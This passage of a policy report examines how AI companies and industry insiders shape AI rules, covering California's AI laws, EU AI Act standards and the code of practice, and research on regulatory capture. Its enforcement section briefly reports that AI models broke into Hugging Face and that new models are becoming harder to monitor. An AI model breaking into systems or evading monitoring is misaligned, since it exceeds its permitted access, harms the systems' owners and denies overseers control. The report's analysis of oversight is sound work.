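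Singer and colleagues accept that SB 53 is only a first step, and that California needs stronger assessment and enough information about serious incidents. Some of the people behind their report have since changed employers. Cuéllar, who also helped lead the Governor's working group, is now at Anthropic. Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, is now at OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, is at the emergency office that receives incident reports. They finished their work on the report before moving, so the moves are not evidence of bias, but government and AI companies both want to hire the people who know enough to design these rules.

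California has begun to rebuild independent checks on AI developers. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system for certifying independent organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires audits of developers' frameworks, so the executive order asked officials to consider such a requirement.

The November recommendations broke more sharply with the 2025 approach. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), "the state, not companies themselves," should set baseline standards, and independent testers should check models throughout training, development and release. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so acting on the recommendations falls to his successor and the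 Legislature.

AI companies are likely to help write California's next AI bills. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reports that legislators at an October 27 oversight hearing promised a package of AI bills and called on AI companies to help craft it. Anthropic had already written to Newsom that courts should be able to block AI programs that pose severe risks.

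Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the first of these bills, AB 1, on December 7. Her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) names the Secure AI Project and Encode AI as co-sponsors, so advocacy groups have again supplied the starting point. According to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026), the bill would place outside auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

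## The EU AI Act's standards and code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, relies on shared texts, whereas California lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework. AI companies helped draft the two main EU texts. Harmonised standards will spell out the duties of firms that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring, education or the courts. A code of practice covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

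The Act depends on these texts because its wording is general. A supplier must reduce a high-risk system's dangers to an "acceptable" level, for instance, but the Act does not specify how much bias in a hiring tool is acceptable. In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to settle such details in ten areas, including risk management and human oversight. The two bodies gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in 2021.

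When the committee finishes a standard, the Commission checks it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to comply with the Act. A company may use another method, but it has to show that the method is good enough. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies corporate lobbying, points out that most suppliers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. For most of these systems, then, no outsider has to confirm before the sale that the company applied the standard correctly.

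### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. The Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, and added others identified in other people's posts or on conference pages. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

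The Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete. The list relies mostly on what people wrote about themselves, and the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies could be from 39% to 68%, depending on where the 57 missing experts worked. Consultants probably have more reason than civil servants to advertise committee work on LinkedIn, which may have inflated their share.

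In January 2025, the European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority of the committee's members. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that according to a questionnaire within the committee, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half.

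Both statements could be true of the same committee. If the questionnaire counted consultants as independent, the Observatory's own figures would show 38% from companies and 62% from everyone else. Who has the majority may therefore depend on how those 24 consultants are classified, and they do not have to declare publicly whom they are paid to represent. Outsiders can't check how the questionnaire classified them, because only participants can access the results.

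Headcounts are a poor guide to who writes the text. An officer on one national committee told the Observatory that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write it. National standards bodies cast the votes. The EU funds four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment, but they cannot vote.

A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reported that Microsoft employees regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations. Corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee on AI, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch. A head of delegation must present the national committee's agreed position, so the job brings influence over the discussion but not a personal vote. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven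 countries who voiced very similar opinions turned out to have the same line manager.

Civil society is still better represented in JTC 21 than in most standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) lists consumer, union, small business and non-profit groups among about 200 participants at the committee's November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. An association of small firms leads the working group responsible for risk and quality management. The Commission pays for some of this participation. Its grants for standards work of all kinds average €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the unions.

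Civil society groups can still face obstacles when they have funding and seats. In an earlier study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, most experts identified prohibitive barriers to meaningful participation by civil society. One expert from a non-profit told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical skill and that companies are the standards' main users. The first reason is sound, but the second is weaker for this law because the people the Act protects, such as rejected job applicants, will never use the standards themselves.

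### A dispute over the word "risk"

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 shows how insiders' wording can enter a European standard through an international one. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, had already published an international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited both that standard and the matching item in JTC 21. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed for Europe to use the international text.

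The problem was ISO's definition of risk. The Commission explained that ISO means risk to the organisation, whereas the Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a company finds that its hiring software wrongly rejects many older applicants. A fix would cost €2 million, and the company expects lawsuits and bad publicity to cost €500,000. If "risk" means risk to the company, leaving the software alone is good risk management. The Act, however, requires the company to reduce the harm to applicants, whatever the lawsuits would cost.

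The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. After an argument that delayed the work by more than a year, JTC 21 agreed to go through the international text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The result was EN 18286, a quality management standard for companies that supply AI systems. According to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a report on the Spanish engineering site Ingenieros.es, the Commission announced the standard's reference in the Official Journal on October 19, 2026.

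If Europe had adopted the international text unchanged, the definition could have become a serious loophole. The company in the example could have followed the standard, left the software biased and still been presumed to comply. The loophole need not have been deliberate. A standard that helps organisations manage themselves can reasonably deal with risks to the organisation, and the expert on both committees said nobody had challenged the definition until it came up in a legal setting. Other standards could have similar problems, since more than a third of those under development in JTC 21 closely resembled international ones. Six of the seven international texts with a listed editor had one from a company.

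### Late standards and a shortened procedure

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. Some of the extra work came from a Commission review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including requirements that were not specific enough and uncertainty about how the standards fitted together. Under their checklist, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests should be reproducible. This is close to a check for loopholes, which regulators in the earlier cases seldom made before a text was final.

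In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts "for information and final comments". Next would come a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. The national bodies normally hold a formal vote after the enquiry, but they could skip it if the enquiry went well.

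CEN and CENELEC called this an exceptional and temporary measure, taken in consultation with the organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. They said JTC 21 had the widest participation ever in European AI standardisation.

Those four organisations lose little from skipping the vote itself, since they could not vote anyway. They lose more because the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. A consumer group could point out a gap in the draft, and companies could go on using the standard with that gap until the new version came out. Choosing experts who were already active also favours employers that can pay someone to attend every meeting.

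In May 2026 legislators passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were missing. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. By then, EN 18286 was the only harmonised standard, and the others were still under development.

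Companies that supply high-risk systems gained time from a delay in a committee where they have many seats. Some of the Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology firms wanted the delay because they preferred to do the work at the international level. But none produced a document to support the suspicion, and the drafts also needed a great deal of repair. Lawmakers openly postponed the duties that the standards support, so the postponement was not a loophole. Nobody can have exploited a gap in the standards themselves yet, because those duties do not apply until the end of 2027.

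### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The Observatory asked the Commission in May 2025 for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. The Commission answered that it held no such documents. On the committee's online platform, officials could see only which national body had appointed each expert. The Observatory had meanwhile complained to the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and the minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

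Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, opened an inquiry in September 2025 with 13 questions. In her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that following a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to show that it complies. She also cited a 2024 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice that these standards form part of EU law. The Commission had told the Observatory that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how, which she found hard to reconcile with the court's rulings.

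In its reply, the Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely. Seven of its officials attend JTC 21 as observers, without drafting or voting. But the Commission refused to open the drafting records, arguing that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal refers to it and that publishing the working documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, saying they would exclude every company that supplies AI systems and deprive the committee of those companies' expertise.

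That last point is a good argument against banning interested experts but not against requiring disclosure, since a consultant who has to name a client can still attend and contribute. The point about legal effect is correct as law, but the committee settles a standard's wording before the standard has legal effect.

Anjinho wrote again in April 2026, noting in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. She closed the case on November 25, 2026, and the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. Anjinho was satisfied that the Commission reviewed the substance of the standards before approving them and was working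 to involve civil society more, but she encouraged it to press the standards bodies for greater transparency and suggested how to do so.

The Commission may soon have a better opportunity to act on them. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, reports that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation to replace the 2012 one. While the drafting records stay closed, an outsider who finds a gap in a JTC 21 standard will have no reliable way to learn who drafted the text.

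### How the code of practice was drafted

For general-purpose models, legislators chose a quicker instrument, a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write it. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

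The companies that make the models had better access than other stakeholders, because they met the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops that the others could not attend. After the first draft, the Observatory wrote that it expected the companies to do most of the work of filling in the code. Separate meetings have a practical benefit, since a company may not want to describe its security measures in front of its rivals and several hundred others. But they also meant that critics could not hear the companies' claims and respond on the spot.

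The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code on July 10, 2025, more than two months after the target date. The code's three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to the most capable models and requires their makers to write and follow a framework much like the one California requires.

| | Harmonised standards | Code of practice |
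|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | Volunteer experts, many from companies | Chairs whom the Commission appointed |
| Companies' advantage | Staff in several national delegations | Separate workshops with the chairs |
| Text that outsiders could read | A draft at the public enquiry | Three drafts and the final code |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes | No |
| Finished by November 2026 | One standard | The whole code |

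In Dessein's terms, the code's chairs took the companies' advice and kept the decision, while the standards process is closer to letting firms draft within limits, because the Commission refuses anything that falls short of the Act. Taking advice was much faster in this case, as the code took less than a year and the standards bodies needed more than three to deliver one standard. The tasks differ, though, because a code can stay general while a standard needs tests that a company can carry out.

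### How discrimination left the mandatory list

The list of "systemic risks" that makers of the most capable models must assess changed across the published drafts. The first draft named six: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The second draft kept discrimination but limited it to illegal discrimination. The third moved it to a separate list of risks that companies need only consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act.

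The final code requires companies to assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but each company decides whether any of these qualifies. The duty to assess discrimination therefore became largely a matter of each company's judgment.

The change suited companies, some of which had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act. It also had a legal basis, because the Act defines systemic risks as ones specific to the most capable models, and software does not need to be very capable to discriminate. The return of fundamental rights in the final version looks like a concession to the critics. The evidence doesn't show whose argument was decisive, because the drafts do not attribute changes to particular comments and what companies told the chairs in the workshops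 is not public. But the change appeared in a published draft, so opponents saw it and had four months to fight it. The drafters of a JTC 21 standard can make a similar change between two meetings without outsiders knowing.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first signatories, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signing brings less benefit than following a harmonised standard, because the code brings no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission had not asked for standards for general-purpose models.

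### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported that enforcement began on August 2, 2026, within weeks of OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

California officials had concluded that their law did not require a report of that incident. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, summarises press reports that the Commission requested more information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents of this kind. The Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.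 The newsletter, dated November 24, mentions no finding that either company had broken the rules.

A measure in one of the code's commitments requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides independent assurance, and to describe this division in its own framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, identifies this measure as the one in the commitment that most needs clarification. It interprets the measure by its wording, context and purpose, and includes a checklist for companies. This gives European companies and watchdogs an interpretation that the company under scrutiny did not write, whereas in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI interpreted its own ambiguous framework when it released the model.

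A clearer text will not help much if nobody can check the facts. Three non-profit groups made this point in an open letter to EU leaders in November, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models performed in safety tests. They also want the Commission to follow up its questions by using its stronger powers, which include testing models itself, fining companies and taking models off the European market.

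## What interviews, statistics and experiments show

Every case described so far is on record because something went wrong or somebody objected. Hydrolevel sued, Amaranth collapsed, and Workday's confidential draft reached a reporter. These cases show that insiders' wording can contain gaps and that firms use gaps. They can't show how often either happens, because clauses that work rarely lead to lawsuits, inquiries or news stories.

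This kind of selection can mislead badly. Suppose legislators pass 1,000 technical laws, half of them with insiders' wording, and 10% of each half contain a loophole, so insider drafting makes no difference. But reporters look harder at laws that industry helped write, so they find 40 of the 50 loopholes in that half and only 10 of the 50 in the other. Insiders would then have worked on 80% of the published cases, and anyone who collected those cases would probably blame the insiders.

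Loopholes can also go unnoticed because the people they affect don't know to complain, such as job applicants who never learn that software scored them. Researchers have tried to get around both problems by interviewing people close to the process, counting copied text, comparing what firms report with what happens to them, and running experiments.

### What experts notice and what newspapers print

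*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, mostly in the United States. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. The interviewer showed each of them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

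| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding facts or choosing which to release | 9 |
| Status | Officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
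| Media capture | Influencing press coverage | 7 |

The table has no separate row for supplying the wording of a rule, which would presumably count as advocacy. The experts thought the earlier contest over what the rule should be about was more important. If they are right, searching a finished bill for company text will miss much of the companies' influence.

Most of the interviewees who worried about capture feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed rules that would keep out competitors, the outcome Stigler's theory predicts. One of them said that AI developers had little to protect because their products were not yet commercially successful. That reason is weaker now that five developers exceed the $500 million revenue threshold in California's law.

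A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have better data and can always produce more of it, much as the military does in debates about strategy. The staffer also recalled a hearing where a cryptocurrency exchange's witnesses were former senior officials, who mixed real expertise with points that suited the company. The workers in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's laboratory experiment behaved similarly.

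Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy had already been captured. They also disagreed about which goals capture would divert policy from. When asked what AI regulation should achieve, they named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in more than half the interviews. These experts could not have agreed on the account of the public interest that Carpenter and Moss ask for.

Wei and colleagues approached nobody who was then working for a company that builds general-purpose AI, so their counts leave out insiders' own accounts. They also showed interviewees a list of channels, which prompts people to recognise the items on it. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but this doesn't show that it changed many rules.

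In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Contested interpretations of existing law were among the most common, so the study addresses the question of who relies on a gap more directly than the interviews do.

The team's two batches of articles show how much selection matters. Researchers had shared the first 25 in a private discussion group because the articles seemed relevant. The other 75 were Reuters stories on AI regulation, sampled from the months around three international AI summits. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first batch and 3% of the second, and the movement of staff between government and industry appeared in 24% and 5%.

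The second batch is not a neutral sample either, because a wire service reports lobbying when a journalist finds out about it, and summits attract announcements. The labels also depended a good deal on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and they marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 and had none in common in 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This improves the final data, but the need for it suggests that another team would produce a different total. Birhane and colleagues write that they did not set out to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Their conclusion that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency is based on more than these counts.

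### Counting copied text

Text matching avoids some of these difficulties because a computer can compare every bill, including those nobody complained about, with every known model bill. The Center for Public Integrity and its newspaper partners searched nearly a million bills and found at least 10,000, or about 1%, that were near-verbatim copies. More than 4,000 of the copies, roughly 0.4% of all the bills, benefited industry.

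Those percentages are lower bounds. The program did not detect bills that borrowed an idea but reworded it, and it could only look for model bills that somebody had collected, so it would have missed Workday's confidential draft. The percentages may also understate the importance of industry-friendly text if it clusters in technical bills that few people read, but the count does not separate those bills out.

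Reporters interviewed more than 50 sponsors of copied bills. Half knew they had used a model bill. Twenty said either that they did not know where the text came from or that they had written at least part of it. Five insisted that the bill was their own work, although several passages matched a model bill almost word for word. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania legislator, had sponsored or co-sponsored 72 copied bills. Members of his chamber recruit co-sponsors with a short memo that need not include the bill's text or its author. When reporters sent him the list, he said he would never support one of the bills, a limit on lawsuits by people with asbestos disease.

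*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, a 2014 paper by the political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, uses an internal scorecard from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) to study which legislators copy its model bills. ALEC is a group in which companies and mostly Republican state legislators write these bills together. By ALEC's account, outside lawyers and companies write most of them. Private prison firms worked on its sentencing bills, and online education companies worked on bills that would make pupils take online courses, so many of the model bills fit the definition of insider drafting.

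The scorecard listed 231 laws that states had based on ALEC models in 1995. Hertel-Fernandez compared these with a survey of legislators from the same year. Some state legislators work full time with staff, while others work part time and meet for a few weeks a year. His statistical model predicted that states whose legislators spent the smallest share of their time on policy would pass 14 ALEC bills, compared with about two where legislators spent the largest share. The typical state passed three. Limited resources mattered mainly where legislators already sympathised with business. The predicted gap between the least and best resourced legislatures was eleven bills in the most conservative state but three in the most liberal, which could have been due to chance.

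He found the same pattern among individual legislators. Of the 1,236 legislators in ten states, just over half had written or sponsored an ALEC bill that year. ALEC models made up about 17% of the bills sponsored by legislators who led no committee, and about 7% for those with three or more leadership posts. Among the most conservative legislators, the figures were 35% and 10%. Committee leaders usually have more staff and know their subject better.

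This is good support for Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy, although they expected committee leaders to get the most help, and the leaders used fewer model bills. Leaders probably get a different kind of help. They have staff to write the text and want data or witnesses, while new members need the whole bill. Patrick Hope, a Virginia legislator, explained why even his progressive colleagues sometimes introduced ALEC bills: "we don't know what we don't know". Virginia had passed 21 of them in 1995, more than any other state.

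Hertel-Fernandez acknowledges that he had only one year of data, from a scorecard that ALEC kept itself. The scorecard was meant for internal use, though, and he could match nearly all its entries for his ten states to actual legislation. He had no similar organisation on the left to compare ALEC with. His results are also correlations, so some other feature of a state could explain both why its legislature is thinly staffed and why it uses ALEC's bills. The political scientist Lynda Powell had argued instead that interest groups have more sway in professional legislatures, where a seat is worth more and campaigns cost more. They may both be right, if money counts for more in professional legislatures such as California's and ready-made text counts for more in thinly staffed ones such as Virginia's.

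A later and much larger count reached a lower figure. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin, in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, trained a program on nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a leading business lobbying group, and ran it on state legislation from 1995 to 2013. They estimated that 10,370 bills and 1,573 laws derived from the proposals. That is about 83 laws a year, compared with the 231 on ALEC's scorecard for 1995. That year may have been unusual, the leak may not have included every proposal, or ALEC may have counted laws that shared a proposal's aim but little of its wording. Estimates of how much law insiders write can evidently differ by a factor of almost three depending on the method.

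In *Copy and Paste Lawmaking*, Hansen, Jansa and Gray confirmed the link with staffing without relying on ALEC. They followed 12 policies that spread across the 50 states between 1982 and 2014, and scored the similarity of each pair of texts by comparing how often each word appeared in them. Less professional legislatures copied more from states that had acted earlier, most likely because they lacked money for staff.

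A state that copies another state's law may still be copying a lobby, if the other state used the lobby's model bill. An earlier study, which Jansa and a colleague summarised for the London School of Economics (2015), found that legislators tended to work from interest groups' model bills rather than other states' laws. It covered only two issues, which is too few to generalise from.

Jansa and Hansen (2020), in *Complexity, resources and text borrowing in state legislatures*, extended the work to 18 policies and found that states reworked complex policies more than simple ones, although the argument about information asymmetry might suggest that legislators would copy complex policies more. Jansa and Hansen had expected well-resourced legislatures to do most of the reworking. If so, a technical bill is riskiest in a state that lacks the staff to scrutinize it.

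All of this evidence concerns who supplied the wording, and none of the counts identifies loopholes. A copied bill may have fewer loopholes than one drafted from scratch.

### Comments, and the calls that come before them

Agencies write most detailed technical rules, and their public dockets make influence easier to study than it is in legislatures. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Agencies seemed to change their final rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but not in the direction others wanted.

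Newer work seems to point the other way. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Love's analysis of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When an agency cited a comment, it left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time. Agencies often cited comments they rejected, especially from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they did this to build a record that would stand up in court. Tran and colleagues also note that studies using computers to compare large numbers of comments with final rules found weak links at best between what commenters asked for and what they got.

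These findings can be reconciled, because an agency can ignore most comments and still lean towards business in the minority of cases where it changes something. Business may also win because its comments are better, which would not be capture. And the comment period may come too late to show much.

*Rulemaking in the Shade* (Wagner, Barnes and Peters, 2011) counts the meetings, calls and letters that the Environmental Protection Agency recorded in its dockets before it proposed each of 90 federal standards for toxic air pollution. Industry averaged about 84 contacts per rule, and public interest groups averaged 0.7. If a company settles a definition with agency staff at that stage, it has no reason to ask for a change in the public comments, so a study of comments will miss its influence.

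Many of the contacts counted were probably requests for data, because an agency that regulates smokestacks has to ask their owners what comes out of them. The study also covered only one programme at one agency. Still, it shows that outsiders were almost entirely absent while staff were drafting the rules, which is when a gap is easiest to prevent.

Tran and colleagues then asked whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical information in their comments on AI. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 AI-related federal requests for comment, removed very short ones, attachments and mass mailings, and used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. Companies were the largest group, with 709 comments.

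For comments of the same length, companies cited fewer sources than almost everyone else, while universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations, which speak for many of the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate, so firms may leave the legal argument to them. About half of the companies' comments cited the company's own work, but that was not unusual, and 38 organisations of various kinds made more than half of all these self-citations.

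Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are not a way to swamp regulators with information. The data support that conclusion but no broader one. A company cannot cite knowledge that nobody has published, and it needs no citation to suggest replacing one word in a definition, such as California's "monitoring", so a count of citations would miss both. Also, many of the 40 dockets were requests for information that led to guidance or reports rather than binding rules, so companies may have had less at stake.

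### When banks measure their own risk

None of the evidence so far covers the people who use a gap in the rules. The best data on them come from banking. Regulators let large banks calculate part of their own capital requirement, and later losses show whether the calculation was honest.

Under the international standards known as Basel II, a bank can estimate how likely each borrower is to default. Riskier loans require more capital, which is expensive, so the bank gains from a low estimate. Researchers can check these self-assessments against actual defaults.

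*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) uses German loan records. German banks moved their loans to model-based regulation in stages, so the same bank had some loans under its own risk models and others under the regulator's fixed formula. The banks systematically understated risk where they used their own models, and those with the most to gain understated it most. In an earlier version of the paper, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer, which suggests they knew those loans were riskier than reported. Large banks, which could afford to build models, expanded their lending at the expense of small ones.

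*The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) studied trading instead of lending. A bank reports a daily loss that it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred, which is less than once a quarter. If its losses exceed that figure several times in a quarter, the figure was probably too low. The paper found that this happened substantially more often after a bank's capital had fallen, and that banks' reports were least informative when the financial system was under the most strain.

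*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) addresses the possibility that results like these come from bad forecasting. Several banks often share one large loan, so each has to estimate the default risk of the same borrower. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates. Bad forecasting alone would produce errors in both directions, and those errors would have no reason to follow a bank's need for capital.

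A firm that judges its own case skews its judgement more when it gains more from doing so. This is the firmest result in this section because three teams found it using different data and methods. Their studies can also separate honest errors from self-serving ones, which Assante's survey of power companies could not.

A bank that knowingly reports a false estimate breaks the rule rather than exploiting a gap in it, though the breach is very hard to prove when the rule leaves so much to the bank's judgement. Large banks had pressed regulators to accept internal models, but none of these studies traces where the rules' wording came from, and the banks that understated risk most were not necessarily those that had lobbied.

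### Experiments on interested advice

Experiments can show cause and effect, which none of the evidence above quite does, but they do so in a simplified setting. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people guess the value of a jar of coins that they saw briefly from a distance. An adviser, who could examine the jar closely, suggested a figure. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate. Others earned more when the guess was high, and in half of those cases the guesser was told so.

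Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 if their interest stayed secret and about $24 if it was disclosed. Guessers went about $3 below the biased adviser's figure when the interest was secret and about $6 below it when it was disclosed. Disclosure therefore raised the advice by about $4 but the discount by only about $3, so guessers who knew of the interest made worse guesses than those who did not.

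The advisers behaved much like the firm in the leniency example, which names a higher number when it expects the lawmaker to reduce it. They may also have felt freer to exaggerate after a warning. Members of Congress who knew that Citigroup had drafted the swaps bill might have looked harder at it, as Representative Kildee thought, but they would also have needed to know how much to correct for the bank's interests.

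Later experiments have been more encouraging. Ismayilov and Potters state their result in the title of their 2013 paper, *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts Nor Helps*. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could turn down the conflict of interest, and many did so when they would have to disclose it, which improved their advice. Insider drafters cannot turn down theirs, because a car company that helps to define an autonomous vehicle, for example, will still make cars afterwards. Its position is closer to that of the advisers in the first experiment.

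None of these subjects heard from an opponent, though. A legislator considering a bill can hear from its opponents, committee staff and sometimes a rival company, any of whom can say how far to discount an expert's advice. The jar experiment is therefore a better model of a late amendment than of a long public fight.

Researchers in the same tradition have also studied how to word a duty. Detailed rules make clear what people must do, and therefore what they can get away with, while vague rules let people interpret them to suit themselves. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2018), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, gave people an editing task and varied how specific the instructions were and whether they appealed to good faith. The results favoured combining specific instructions with an appeal to good faith. That fits the cases in this report,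 such as the swaps guidance, which failed on a precise test of "guarantee". But the participants were editing text for small payments, with no lawyers to advise them and little reason to look for loopholes.

The central question is whether an expert's knowledge is worth the bias that comes with it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) examines this in the committees of scientists that score grant applications at the U.S. National Institutes of Health. Reviewers favoured applicants who worked in their own area, but they were also better at telling good applications from bad ones in that area. Li used later publications and citations to measure quality, and found that the benefit of expertise slightly outweighed the harm from bias. Choosing only impartial reviewers might therefore have led to worse decisions.

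Dessein's theory predicts a result like that when the bias is modest. But the comparison with insider drafting is loose. Reviewers don't vote on their own applications, while an insider drafter is more like an applicant who helps write the scoring rules. The reviewers also sat on a committee with colleagues from other fields. If the benefit of their expertise only narrowly outweighed the harm from their bias under those conditions, the reverse may well be true when the expert works for the regulated firm and nobody else in the room understands the clause.

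### Which link each method reaches

Set against the four questions, the evidence is strong at both ends and thin in the middle.

| Method | Who supplied the words | What the words leave out | Who relied on the gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert interviews | General impressions | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |
| Text matching | Yes, if the model is known | Not studied | Not studied | Whether the bill passed |
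| Dockets and comments | Partly, from requests and contacts | Not studied | Not studied | Changes between draft and final rule |
| Banks' own risk estimates | Not studied | Known in advance | Yes, bank by bank | Too little capital for the risk |
| Advice experiments | Fixed by the experimenter | Not studied | Not studied | Worse guesses, in a laboratory |

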